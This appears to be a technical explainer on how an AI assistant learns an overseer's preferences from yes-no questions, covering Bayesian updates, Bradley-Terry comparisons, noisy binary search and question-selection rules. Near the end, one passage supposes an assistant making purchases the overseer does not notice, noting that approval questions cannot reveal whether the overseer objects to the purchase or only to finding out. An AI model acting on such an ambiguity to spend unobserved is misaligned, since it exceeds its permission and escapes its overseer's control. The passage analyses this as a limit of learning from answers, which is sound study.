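# Learning an overseer's preferences by asking yes-no questions

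## How a system learns preferences from yes-no answers

Preference elicitation means asking someone questions to find out what they want, so that another person or a machine can choose on their behalf. Designers of recommender systems, economists and planners of patient care all use it. In AI it matters most for systems that act for someone, such as a robot that carries things around a kitchen or a software agent with access to a person's email and bank card. The *overseer* is the person who answers the system's questions and whose preferences it has to learn. The simplest question the system can ask is a *binary question*, which has exactly two possible answers, such as yes and no, or option A and option B.

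### Why ask at all

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) considers an assistant that receives an ambiguous request. If the assistant acts without asking, it has to guess what the user meant, and a wrong guess may lead it to do something that nobody can undo. Asking takes some of the user's time, so the assistant asks only when the expected result of acting after the answer, minus a penalty for the exchange, is better than the expected result of acting now.

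Suppose a correct guess is worth 10 to the user and a wrong one is worth nothing. With two equally likely readings, guessing yields 5 on average and a truthful answer raises that to 10, so a question is worth asking if its burden on the user is less than 5. If one reading has a probability of 95%, guessing yields 9.5 on average, and the burden must be less than 0.5. The case for asking is weaker still when the user can easily correct a wrong action, because the system also learns from the user's reaction. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues allowed such corrections in their tests, their system often found no benefit in asking first.

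A more theoretical reason to ask comes from *assistance games*, in which a person and an assistant share one *reward function*, a rule that gives each outcome or behaviour a number for how much the overseer wants it, but only the person knows the function at the start. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) argues that this gives the assistant an incentive to interact with the user to learn it. The paper contrasts this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots, in which a model learns to produce responses that human raters score highly. Training for highly rated single responses discourages clarifying questions. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) argues that the same uncertainty gives a robot a reason to leave its off switch working, if it treats a human's decision to switch it off as evidence about what the human wants.

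The assistant needs a model of how the person will respond, and Laidlaw and colleagues warn that a poor model can produce an assistant that does badly with real people. Most of the difficulties with binary questions arise because the assistant needs this model.

### Why only two answers

People are bad at putting numbers on what they want. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, treat this as the main obstacle to writing down a reward function, and prefer yes-no questions because they take less thought than giving an exact value. Demonstrations can also be difficult to give. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, note that a robot arm with many joints is hard to steer by hand. With text, comparing two responses is often much easier than writing an ideal one, which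 is a reason Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give for the wide use of comparisons in training language models.

Yes-no answers are also easy to model. For each preference the overseer might have, the system needs only the probability of a yes, since the probability of a no is one minus that.

A yes-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and it carries a full bit only when both answers were equally likely beforehand and the person makes no mistakes. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011) uses this limit to derive a minimum number of comparisons for ranking a set of objects. Real answers usually carry less than one bit. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, shows that a person's choices can look as random as coin tosses and contain almost nothing about what they value. The limit slows learning, but a long enough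 series of yes-no questions can in principle convey a complicated preference, because any message can be written in binary. Arbital's *Safe AI from question-answering* makes this point about binary in a setting where the machine answers the questions.

It is unclear whether the low effort per answer makes up for the number of answers needed. In a user study for *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2018), participants answered about 15 comparisons a minute, but only 8 to 10 questions that asked them to rank or group options. They still liked ranking best. The number of comparisons also grows quickly, since *m* options make *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairs. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), a study of assistive robots for people with paralysis, covering every pair took 153 comparisons, which is a lot for someone who tires easily.

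### Approval, comparison and attribute questions

An *approval question* asks whether the system may take an action. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) uses the example of a robot that crosses a room with a vase in it. The robot picks an action and the person approves or disapproves. A no rules the action out but doesn't show how bad it would have been. In the example, breaking the vase on carpet is mild harm and breaking it on a hard floor is severe harm, but a bare no puts both in the severe category. The paper also defines a more informative format in which the person names the severity as well, though this takes the person more effort.

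Approval questions suit software agents. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that carries out routine, reversible actions on its own, announces riskier ones and gives the user a short time to cancel them, and asks for explicit approval before doing anything irreversible or expensive. The user can set these boundaries by hand, or the agent can learn them from what the user tends to approve.

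In a *comparison*, the overseer says which of two options they prefer. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) reproduces one from a study of kidney allocation. Patient A works 10 hours a week, has three elderly dependents and has waited five years. Patient B works 30 hours a week, has no elderly dependents and has waited one year. Only one kidney is available, and either patient would gain 25 years of life from it. Choosing A is some evidence that a participant gives weight to dependents or waiting time, but it doesn't show which. It is no evidence about the weight they give to years of life gained, because those are the same for both patients.

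A comparison also doesn't show whether either option is acceptable. Anand and Saisubramanian's robot can ask which of two actions is safer, and when both are safe or both are unsafe, the person picks one at random. The robot then records the chosen action as acceptable and the other as unacceptable, so in these cases one of the two labels is always wrong. The robot could avoid this error by asking whether the person approves of each action.

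An *attribute question*, such as "Do you want fiction?", asks about a property that many options share. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had a language model write such questions, including "Do you enjoy reading articles about health and wellness?" One answer gives evidence about every article with that property, and the person does not have to read any of them first. But the property may be too coarse. Li and colleagues point out that someone who likes tennis articles might follow the professional circuit or might want to improve their own serve. An open-ended question could reveal which, but it is harder to answer, and the answer is much harder to turn into probabilities.

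*A Markovian Formalism for Active Querying* (Ijju, 2023) describes questions about single items, comparisons and questions about features as different actions in a single decision process, where each answer updates what the system has learned.

### The learning loop

In this example, an assistant has to find the one book its overseer wants out of ten. The set-up follows *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis, 2023), which used lists of ten products from an online shop.

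The loop begins with a *hypothesis class*, the set of possible preferences that the system considers. Here it has ten members, one per book. The system then assigns each hypothesis a *prior*, its probability before any answers. With no information favoring any book, each gets 1/10. The assistant then asks a question, such as "Do you want fiction?", and the overseer answers yes.

To use the answer, the assistant needs a *response model*: the assumed probability of each answer, given the overseer's preferences and the question. The crudest one gives a yes probability 1 if the wanted book is fiction and 0 if it is not. Bayes' theorem then yields the *posterior*, the probabilities after the answer:

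$$P(h \mid q, a) = \frac{P(a \mid q, h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(a \mid q, h')\,P(h')}$$

Here *h* is a hypothesis, *q* the question and *a* the answer. The system multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability of the observed answer under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. If four of the ten books are fiction, the probability of each of those four rises from 1/10 to 1/4, and the other six drop to zero.

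The posterior then serves as the prior for the next question. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) writes out this step for a series of question-and-answer pairs. The system can pick the next question at random (*random selection*) or based on what it has learned so far (*active selection*). It stops when its estimate is certain enough or when the overseer doesn't want to answer any more questions.

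With ten books, a computer can store every probability, but most real problems are too big for that. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies a robot arm whose reward function is a weighted sum of features, such as the distance between a coffee cup and a laptop. Each hypothesis is a full set of weights. There are infinitely many, so the program keeps a sample to represent the rest. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use sentences about what the user meant as hypotheses, and have a language model propose a handful and score how well each fits the conversation.

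### Answers with errors: the Bradley-Terry model

A response model of ones and zeros is unforgiving. One careless answer sends the right book to zero, and no later answer can bring it back, because Bayes' theorem only multiplies. So most systems allow for mistakes, and for comparisons the standard way of doing so is the *Bradley-Terry model*:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

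where *r*(*A*) and *r*(*B*) are the values of the two options to the overseer. If the values are equal, the probability is one half. As the gap grows, the better option becomes a near-certain choice. Errors are therefore common on close calls and rare on obvious ones.

For example, an assistant books train journeys without knowing what an hour of the overseer's time is worth. It assigns equal prior probabilities to three values, £5, £15 and £25. It offers the overseer a fast train that takes two hours and costs £60, or a slow one that takes four hours and costs £30. The fast train saves two hours for an extra £30, so it is £20 better at £25 an hour, equally good at £15 and £20 worse at £5. In units of £10, these differences are +2, 0 and −2. The overseer picks the fast train.

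| An hour is worth | Value of fast minus slow | Probability of choosing fast | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £5 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| £15 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| £25 | +2 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.59 |

Each value in the posterior column is the product of the two values before it, divided by the sum of these products, 0.5. The £5 hypothesis is now unlikely but not ruled out. The probability of the £15 hypothesis is unchanged, because both answers were equally likely under it. The answer reduced the assistant's uncertainty from 1.58 to 1.27 bits, or by about a third of a bit.

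Now suppose the price gap on the next trip is £40 and the overseer takes the slow train. The same arithmetic gives 16%, 51% and 33%, making £15 the most likely value. Neither answer was conclusive, and the second partly reversed the effect of the first, as normally happens when learning from noisy answers.

The formula uses only differences in value, so, as Liu and colleagues stress, adding the same amount to every option changes nothing, and comparisons alone cannot establish how good the options are in absolute terms. The result also depends on the unit. If the assistant had counted in single pounds, the differences would have been +20, 0 and −20, and the first answer would have cut the £5 hypothesis practically to zero instead of to 8%, with £15 still at a third and £25 at two thirds. The choice of unit is therefore an assumption about how reliably this person chooses. Other curves are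 possible. Bıyık and colleagues use the probit model, which replaces the logistic curve with one based on the normal distribution.

### A spending limit

For example, an assistant that can buy things for its overseer might have to learn the most it may spend without asking, in whole pounds from 1 to 1,024. Each of the 1,024 possible limits is a hypothesis, and with no other information each has a prior probability of 1/1,024.

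The assistant asks approval questions such as "May I spend £513 without checking with you?" If the overseer never errs, a yes rules out every spending limit below £513, and a no rules out every limit of £513 or more. Regan and Boutilier similarly ask whether the reward for an action is at least some amount, and each answer raises the lower bound on that reward or reduces the upper bound.

If the overseer errs one time in ten, a single answer doesn't entirely rule out any of the possible limits. Half of them are 513 or above, so after a yes, that half has 90% of the probability and the lower half has 10%.

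### What the method takes for granted

The calculation is valid for any overseer, but whether the posterior is meaningful depends on six assumptions. A failure of any of them is a *misspecification*, a mismatch between what the system assumes and the person's actual preferences or way of answering. Keswani and colleagues name several of these assumptions as common premises of active selection.

1. Preferences are fixed. The loop combines the first answer with the fortieth as though both concerned the same limit. An overseer who starts at £50 and relaxes to £300 after a month of sensible purchases has given answers to two different questions.

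2. The true preferences lie in the hypothesis class. Perhaps the overseer would allow £200 for groceries and £20 for gadgets. No single number describes that, but the posterior can still settle on one, and nothing in the probabilities need give the problem away.

3. Errors are independent, and less likely than correct answers. With a 10% error rate, one yes to £513 gives odds of 9 to 1 that the limit is at least that high, and a second yes to the same question gives 81 to 1. That is right if mistakes are passing slips. If the overseer misread the question and misreads it again, the second yes adds nothing and the odds should have stayed at 9 to 1. A wrong answer that comes back on repetition is a *persistent error*. Someone who is wrong more often than right pushes the posterior away from the truth.

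4. The system knows the form of the error. A constant 10% is one form. Bradley-Terry is another, with most mistakes close to the limit, where £510 and £515 feel much the same. A system that supposes a 1% error rate when the real one is 10% will be 99% sure after an answer that warrants 90%.

5. Asking does not alter the answer. A question about £900 might make £300 seem modest to an overseer who would have refused it an hour earlier.

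6. The overseer understands what the system shows them. "May I spend £40?" is a different question if the £40 recurs every month and the overseer has not noticed. Merker and colleagues observe that the usual Bradley-Terry model contains no account of attention at all. Xing separates comparisons that are hard because the options are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. Either can produce an even split of answers, and under Bradley-Terry an even split always implies equal value. The hidden cases worry Xing more, since a fluent but subtly misleading response is exactly the kind of thing an overseer would reject if they saw the flaw.

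## How many questions are needed in theory

A series of *k* yes-no answers can turn out in at most $2^k$ ways. To tell *N* hypotheses apart, a system needs a different series of answers for each, so $2^k$ must be at least *N*, and *k* at least $\log_2 N$. For the 1,024 possible spending limits, the system needs at least ten questions.

If the overseer never errs, ten questions are also enough. Suppose the limit is £300. The assistant asks about £513 and the overseer says no, which leaves the limits from £1 to £512. It then asks about £257 (yes), £385 (no), £321 (no), £289 (yes), £305 (no), £297 (yes), £301 (no), £299 (yes) and £300 (yes). Each answer halves the number of possible limits, and after the tenth only £300 remains.

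The average can be lower when some limits are more likely than others. Dagan, Filmus and colleagues (2018) recall in *The entropy of lies* the classical result that the best series of questions takes between *H* and *H* + 1 questions on average, where *H* is the entropy of the prior (its uncertainty in bits). If the assistant gives £50 a probability of 50% and spreads the rest evenly over the other limits, the entropy is about 6 bits. The assistant can then find the limit in at most 8 questions on average by asking only about amounts.

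### Generalized binary search

Spending limits have an order, so the question in the middle is easy to find. Most preferences have no such order. Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, analyzes a method that works without one:

1. For each available question, count how many of the remaining hypotheses predict a yes and how many predict a no.
2. Ask the question with the most even split.
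3. Discard every hypothesis that predicted the other answer, and start again until one is left.

The method considers only the next question. Planning the whole series optimally is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves large cases efficiently. According to *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010), the method asks on average at most $\ln(1/p_{\min}) + 1$ times as many questions as the best plan, where $p_{\min}$ is the prior probability of the least likely hypothesis. For 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, this factor is 7.9. In practice it can be far smaller. *Group-based Query Learning for rapid diagnosis in time-critical situations* (2009) applied the method to a database of 298 toxic chemicals and 79 symptoms. The method identified a chemical after 8.3 questions on average, compared with a minimum of 8.2 for 298 equally likely chemicals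 and 20.3 for questions in random order.

Nowak proved that, under two conditions, generalized binary search finds the right hypothesis after at most

$$\left\lceil \frac{\log N}{\log (1/\lambda)} \right\rceil \quad \text{questions, where} \quad \lambda = \max\left\{\frac{1+c^*}{2},\ \frac{k+1}{k+2}\right\}$$

Here λ is the largest share of the hypotheses that can remain after a question. It depends on two numbers, $c^*$ and *k*, which describe how the questions relate to the hypotheses.

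A mixture of questions is balanced if every hypothesis predicts a yes to about half of the questions drawn from it. The number $c^*$ is close to 0 if such a mixture exists, and close to 1 if, under every mixture, some hypothesis nearly always predicts the same answer. For spending limits, a mixture that asks "May I spend £1?" and "May I spend £1,025?" equally often is perfectly balanced, because every hypothesis predicts a yes to the first and a no to the second.

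It must be possible to go from any question to any other in steps that each change the predictions of at most *k* hypotheses. Going from £1 to £1,025 a pound at a time changes one prediction per step, so *k* is 1.

Together the conditions guarantee that some question splits the hypotheses nearly evenly. At £1 all the hypotheses predict yes, and at £1,025 all predict no. Since only one prediction changes at each step, the hypotheses must be almost evenly divided somewhere in between, and the same is true of whatever hypotheses are left after several answers. With $c^*$ = 0 and *k* = 1, λ is 2/3 and the bound for the spending limit is 18 questions. That is more than the ten it takes because the proof allows for cases such as three remaining hypotheses of which a question removes only one.

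The result also covers comparisons between options described by features. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) describes the usual set-up. The overseer's preferences are a list of weights θ, one per feature, and *q* lists the differences between the two options' features. The overseer picks the first option if $\theta^\top q$ is at least zero. For N hypotheses of this form, Nowak's bound is about $1.7 \log_2 N$ questions, whatever the number of features. More features require more hypotheses to cover the possible weights with the same precision, but the number of questions then grows only in proportion to the number of features.

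Learning from approval questions can take many more questions than learning from comparisons. Suppose the overseer approves an action when the weighted sum of its features exceeds a threshold, and each feature has a fixed range. A strict overseer may approve only one combination of extreme feature values. With ten features there are 1,024 such combinations, and the assistant may have to try them all. The guarantee for comparisons holds only if the assistant can construct any pair it needs. If it has to choose from a fixed pool of options, the pool may not contain pairs that give near-even splits.

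### When no question splits the hypotheses

Suppose the overseer trusts exactly one of 1,024 suppliers, and the assistant can ask about only one supplier at a time. Each no removes only one hypothesis, so any method may need as many as 1,023 questions. Nowak gives an equivalent case in which each hypothesis predicts a yes only within its own interval and the intervals don't overlap. If the assistant may ask about groups of suppliers, such as whether the trusted one is among the first 512 on a list, ten questions are enough. The number of questions therefore depends as much on what the assistant may ask as on how many hypotheses it has.

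Rules with exceptions cause the same problem, and it is harder to avoid. The rule "any purchase under £50 is fine" might have 1,000 rivals, each of which adds one forbidden shop. If the plain rule is true, each answer about a shop eliminates one rival. Asking "Is there any shop I should avoid?" would cover all the rivals at once, but only if the overseer can recall every exception. The assistant could also start with a low prior for exceptions. If the 1,000 rivals together get 5%, the assistant assigns 95% probability to the plain rule before it asks anything, but that confidence comes from its designers, not the overseer.

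### Independent errors

Now suppose the overseer has an independent 15% chance of answering wrongly each time a question is asked. If ten questions are asked once each, all ten answers are correct with probability $0.85^{10}$, or about 20%. One wrong answer makes ordinary halving end at the wrong limit. The obvious remedy is to ask each question several times and use the majority answer.

| Times each question is asked | Total questions | Chance of finding the right limit |
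|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20% |
| 3 | 30 | 53% |
| 5 | 50 | 76% |
| 7 | 70 | 89% |
| 9 | 90 | 95% |

Repeating each question works, but it is wasteful, because a point that later answers would have settled anyway gets as many repetitions as one that remains in doubt. Nowak's analysis shows that the waste grows with the size of the problem, because a longer search has more steps that can go wrong, so each step needs more repetitions.

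A better method keeps every hypothesis and gives each a probability, which the system updates by Bayes' theorem with an assumed error rate of β. The system next asks the question that splits the total probability most evenly between hypotheses that predict yes and those that predict no. For ordered hypotheses such as spending limits, this method is called *probabilistic bisection*.

With β at 15%, a yes to £513 gives the upper half of the limits a probability of 85%. The assistant would ask about £769 next under ordinary halving, but the weighted method chooses £724 because limits of £724 or more have half of the total probability. If the overseer says no, the limits from £513 to £723 have 60% and those of £724 or more have 15%. Those below £513 rise from 15% to 25%, which makes the earlier yes slightly more doubtful. If the overseer keeps saying no, the assistant will return to the lower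 half without repeating a question.

In *Collaborative 20 Questions for Target Localization*, Tsiligkaridis, Sadler and Hero (2013) report that asking questions whose true answer is equally likely to be yes or no leaves the least expected uncertainty after any given number of questions, provided that the overseer is equally likely to err in either case. Otherwise the best split is slightly uneven. If an overseer says yes to 25% of questions whose true answer is no, and no to 5% of questions whose true answer is yes, the ideal question has a 54% chance that its true answer is yes.

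How many questions the weighted method needs follows from how much an answer can convey. With an error rate of *p*, that is at most

$$1 - H(p) = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p) \ \text{bits}$$

This quantity is the capacity of a binary symmetric channel, a line that flips each transmitted bit with probability *p*. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) explicitly connects it to searching. When *p* is 15%, the capacity is 0.39 bits. The spending limit takes 10 bits to specify, so the estimate is 10/0.39, or about 26 questions, roughly half as many as five-fold repetition uses.

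This estimate is close to the minimum. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) proves that a method with a failure probability of δ needs at least about (1 − δ) times this number of questions on average when *N* is large. The factor 1 − δ appears because a system that may fail 5% of the time could skip the questions and guess in about 5% of cases.

Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2021) prove in *Noisy searching* that weighted updates reach the estimate, apart from terms that grow more slowly than $\log N$. Those terms still matter with only 1,024 hypotheses. For a variant in which the overseer can also reply "that's exactly my limit", they give an explicit upper bound of $(\log_2 N + \log_2(1/\delta) + 1)/(1 - H(p))$ questions on average, which is 39 for 95% confidence. Nowak's guarantee for the general case, where the hypotheses don't need to be ordered, is much looser. Applied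 to the spending limit with the best choice of β, it requires 134 questions for the same confidence. It also requires β to be larger than the true error rate, so a designer who isn't sure how often the overseer errs should guess high.

All these figures assume the same 15% error rate at every amount. Under the Bradley-Terry model, errors become more common as the amount in the question approaches the true limit. An answer that is wrong 45% of the time carries 0.007 bits, so it takes about 138 such answers to get one bit. An assistant might therefore learn after a few questions that the limit is around £300 but never find out whether it is £300 or £301. Tsiligkaridis and colleagues make a similar assumption in their model of human answers, where the value of a person's help rises at first, then gradually falls once the remaining uncertainty is too fine for the person to resolve.

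### Persistent errors

*Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) points out that Nowak's guarantees for noisy answers assume that errors are independent each time the system repeats a question. If errors are persistent, asking five times gives the same answer five times. The assistant then uses 50 questions instead of ten, and its chance of finding the limit stays at 20%. If it treats the repeated answers as independent, it also becomes far too confident.

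*Group-based Query Learning* gives the example of someone exposed to a toxic chemical who may not report a symptom because it hasn't started yet. Asking again a minute later doesn't help, but asking different questions might. The paper shows that a system can correct up to *e* persistent errors if any two hypotheses predict different answers to at least 2*e* + 1 separate questions. Limits of £500 and £520 predict different answers to 20 questions, one for each amount from £501 to £520, so asking all of them would settle which limit is right even with nine wrong answers. Limits of £513 and £514 differ on only one question, so no other question can reveal the mistake if the overseer answers it wrongly.

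The same thing happens when a system uses comparisons to rank a set of options. Two options next to each other in the true order compare the same way with every other option, so only comparing them directly can show which is better. Ten options in an unknown order have nine such pairs. If the persistent error rate is 15%, all nine comparisons are right only 23% of the time. That is the highest possible chance of a perfect ranking, even if the overseer compares all 45 pairs. For 20 options, it is 5%.

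An approximate ranking is still possible when the error rate is below 25%. In *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults*, Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2025) give a method that, with high probability, puts each of *n* options within a constant times $\log n$ places of its true position. They also prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The method uses about as many comparisons as sorting without errors. So persistent errors limit the precision of a ranking more than they increase the number of comparisons needed, as long as the errors on different pairs are unrelated.

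That condition is easy to violate. If an overseer has misread "without checking with me" as "without a receipt", they will answer the wrong question for every amount in the series, and asking about other amounts will only confirm the mistake. A second overseer with the same preferences could help. Tsiligkaridis and colleagues show that the capacities of several respondents add up if their errors are independent.

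Generalized binary search is a poor choice when errors are persistent. Golovin and colleagues represent such errors by making copies of each hypothesis, one for every pattern of wrong answers, and then look for the right group of copies. Generalized binary search may waste questions telling apart copies within a group. They construct a case of this grouping problem with *n* hypotheses in which one question would be enough, but generalized binary search takes *n*/2 on average. They also provide a different greedy rule with a guarantee. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) describes the general theory of persistent errors as much less developed than that of repeatable ones.

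### A fixed number of lies

Older theory assumes that the number of wrong answers is limited but that they may fall in the worst possible places. In the Rényi-Ulam game, one player thinks of a number and the other finds it by asking yes-no questions. The first player may lie up to *k* times. Dagan and colleagues cite the known result that *N* equally likely numbers require roughly $\log_2 N + k \log_2 \log_2 N$ questions.

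For one lie and 1,024 numbers, the formula gives 13.3. A counting argument shows that at least 14 questions are needed. With *m* questions, there may be no lie, or any one of the *m* answers may be the lie, so each number needs its own *m* + 1 series of answers. This means $2^m$ must be at least 1,024(*m* + 1), which first happens at *m* = 14. Asking every question three times and taking the majority answer would take 30 questions.

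The more efficient strategies work because later answers can reveal a lie. Suppose the limit is £300 and the overseer wrongly says yes to £513. The search moves to the upper half, where the true answer to every question is no, so the overseer says no to £769, £641 and £577. If the limit really were in the upper half, a run of *r* noes would have a probability of only $2^{-r}$. Dagan and colleagues check for such runs after each question. When they find one, they ask the suspicious question 2*k* + 1 times and continue from there.

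If the overseer's errors are random, a system can reach any confidence short of certainty as long as the error rate is below one half. If lies are capped instead, the system can be certain, but only if the cap holds. When the cap is a share of all answers, the system can guarantee finding the right answer only if that share is below one third, because a liar can place the lies where they do the most harm. Random errors are the more natural assumption for a well-meaning overseer who sometimes slips. Neither theory covers persistent errors, where the overseer gives the same wrong answer each time a question is repeated. Three such answers count as three lies, so a strategy that allows for only one will fail.

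### Guarantees for noisy comparisons

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) studies comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model. The system has a pool of paired chatbot responses, each pair described by *d* features, and must correctly predict which response is preferred in every pair. The number of labels it needs depends mainly on the near-ties, and grows as 1/ε² when two responses differ in value by ε.

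Standard designs for choosing questions try to reduce uncertainty about all pairs. Zhao and Jun observe that this wastes labels on pairs whose winner is already clear, even if the size of the difference isn't. In their example, there are *d* unrelated pairs, and the two options differ in value by 1 in every pair except the last, where they differ by ε. The standard approach needs on the order of *d*/ε² labels, while theirs needs on the order of *d* + 1/ε². With 20 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 2,000 labels against 120, ignoring constants and logarithms. They also prove a lower bound on the number of labels needed. The leading term of their guarantee matches it, up to constants and logarithms, provided that no pair differs too much in value.

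Most of those 120 labels go to one pair between which the overseer is nearly indifferent. An assistant that only has to act well could leave that pair unresolved and lose little. Zhao and Jun want the whole order because a reward model has to rank mediocre responses as well as find the best one. Their guarantee also requires the algorithm to ask all the selected questions again at the end, since the statistical bound they use doesn't hold for answers that influenced which questions were chosen. This second round wouldn't help if the overseer's errors were persistent, meaning that the same question always got the same wrong answer.

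Where there is only one unknown number, comparisons can be as efficient as the search for a spending limit. Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*, want to learn how someone weighs losses to different groups. They assume that the person judges an outcome by

$$\left(\sum_g w_g s_g^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

where $s_g$ is the loss to group *g*, $w_g$ is its known weight, and *p* is unknown. At *p* = 1 only the average loss counts, which is the utilitarian view. As *p* grows, the worst-off group counts for more, until at infinity nothing else matters.

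Each comparison tests whether *p* is above or below some value. Suppose two groups have equal weight. Policy A causes a loss of 6 for one group and none for the other, while policy B causes a loss of 4 for both. A is better on average, B is better for the worst-off, and the two are equally good at *p* = 1.71, so someone who chooses A has a *p* below 1.71. Becquey and colleagues prove that the number of questions needed grows only with the logarithm of the required precision. The proof assumes that the answers reflect one fixed *p*. When they put the questions to language models, the result depended on where the search began, so finishing in few questions didn't show that the method had found a stable value.

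### When the model is wrong

Bradley-Terry imposes a strict pattern on choices. If the odds of choosing A over B are 4 to 1, and of B over C also 4 to 1, the odds of A over C must be 16 to 1. Real choices need not follow this pattern. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when they don't, the fit converges, with enough data, to the Bradley-Terry model whose choice probabilities are closest to the real ones. Closeness is measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, averaged over pairs according to how often each pair appeared.

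Because of that average, the result depends on which questions the system asked. Suppose an overseer chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each 80% of the time. If all three pairs appear equally often, the best fit gives the options equal values and predicts 50% for every pair. If the system asks only about A versus B and B versus C, the model fits both pairs exactly but predicts that the overseer would choose A over C 94% of the time, when the true figure is 20%. Active selection decides which pairs appear, so when the model is misspecified, it also affects which preferences the system learns.

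More data doesn't remove the error caused by assuming the wrong model of choice. Pukdee and colleagues trained models on simulated choices, some of which followed the Bradley-Terry model and some of which didn't. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the choices followed Bradley-Terry, and from 10.2 to 6.6 when they didn't. The learned values approached the same target in both cases, so an observer could not have detected the problem from the values alone.

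Nowak offers some protection for yes-no questions when the true preferences may lie outside the hypothesis class. The *agnostic* version of generalized binary search divides the questions into three equal parts. It selects the first third actively, draws the second at random, and picks a hypothesis from each of these two thirds. It then uses the last third to ask random questions on which the two hypotheses disagree, and keeps the one that makes fewer mistakes. On average, the error rate of the chosen hypothesis exceeds that of the better of the two by at most $\sqrt{3/n}$, where *n* is the total number of questions. For 300 questions, that is 10 percentage points. The chosen hypothesis is still only a good approximation from within the class, and the guarantee applies to situations like those from which the system drew its random questions.

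### What no set of answers can settle

Some differences remain however many questions the overseer answers. Bayes' theorem shows why. For two hypotheses $h_1$ and $h_2$,

$$\frac{P(h_1 \mid q, a)}{P(h_2 \mid q, a)} = \frac{P(a \mid q, h_1)}{P(a \mid q, h_2)} \cdot \frac{P(h_1)}{P(h_2)}$$

If each answer has the same probability under both hypotheses, the first fraction on the right is always 1, and the odds between the hypotheses stay equal to the prior odds.

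Comparisons cannot determine the zero point of a reward function. In the error-free set-up of *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, they cannot determine its scale either, because doubling all the weights never changes the sign of $\theta^\top q$. Errors contain some information about scale, since an overseer who cares more about a difference makes fewer mistakes about it. But an overseer who cares twice as much and chooses half as reliably gives exactly the same answers. Gaps in the questions can also leave preferences undetermined. If a system only compares films with films and books with books, it cannot learn whether the overseer would rather have a good film or a good book, unless its model links the two through shared features.

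Different combinations of preferences and errors can also produce the same pattern of answers. An overseer with a limit of £300 who always answers as though it were £400 gives the same answers as one whose limit is £400. Similarly, an overseer who errs 15% of the time is indistinguishable from one who wants the exact opposite and errs 85% of the time. Only the assumption that people are right more often than wrong rules out the interpretation with the 85% error rate.

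Many of these ambiguities are harmless because the hypotheses lead to the same actions, but some are not. Suppose one hypothesis is that the overseer objects to purchases over £300, and another is that the overseer objects to finding out about them. Asking for approval reveals the purchase to the overseer, so both hypotheses predict the same answer to every question the assistant can ask. They lead to different actions once the assistant can make such a purchase without the overseer noticing.

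## Rules for choosing the next question

Generalized binary search asks the question that splits the remaining hypotheses most evenly, which works well when every hypothesis predicts a definite answer. When the overseer sometimes errs, a hypothesis *h* gives only a probability $p_h$ of a yes (or, in a comparison, of option A). The system's own prediction is the average of these probabilities, weighted by the posterior:

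$$\bar p = \sum_h P(h)\,p_h$$

Selection rules differ in what they compute from these numbers, and the differences matter a lot.

### Uncertainty sampling

*Uncertainty sampling* picks the question whose answer is hardest to predict. The score is the entropy of the answer,

$$H(\bar p) = -\bar p \log_2 \bar p - (1-\bar p)\log_2(1-\bar p)$$

which peaks at 1 bit when $\bar p$ is 50%. Such questions lie nearest the *decision boundary*, where the system's best guess switches from yes to no.

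But a prediction of 50% can arise either because every hypothesis predicts 50% or because the hypotheses disagree. Suppose an assistant is ordering dinner and thinks it equally likely that the overseer loves or hates spicy food. It could ask whether they would like a green plate or a blue one. Every hypothesis predicts 50% for green, because the assistant has no reason to think the overseer cares. Or it could ask whether they would like a curry or an omelette. The hypotheses on which they love spice predict the curry with 95% probability, and the others predict it with 5%. The average is again 50%, so the two questions get the same score. The assistant would learn nothing about spice from the answer about plates, but if the overseer chooses the curry, the probability that they love spice rises from 50% to 95%.

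Uncertainty sampling can get stuck on questions like the one about plates. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues note in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) that such rules can keep returning to points near the boundary or in noisy regions, because they don't separate uncertainty about the model from noise in the answers. More answers reduce the uncertainty about the model but not the noise, so the predicted chance of a yes to a purely noisy question stays at 50%.

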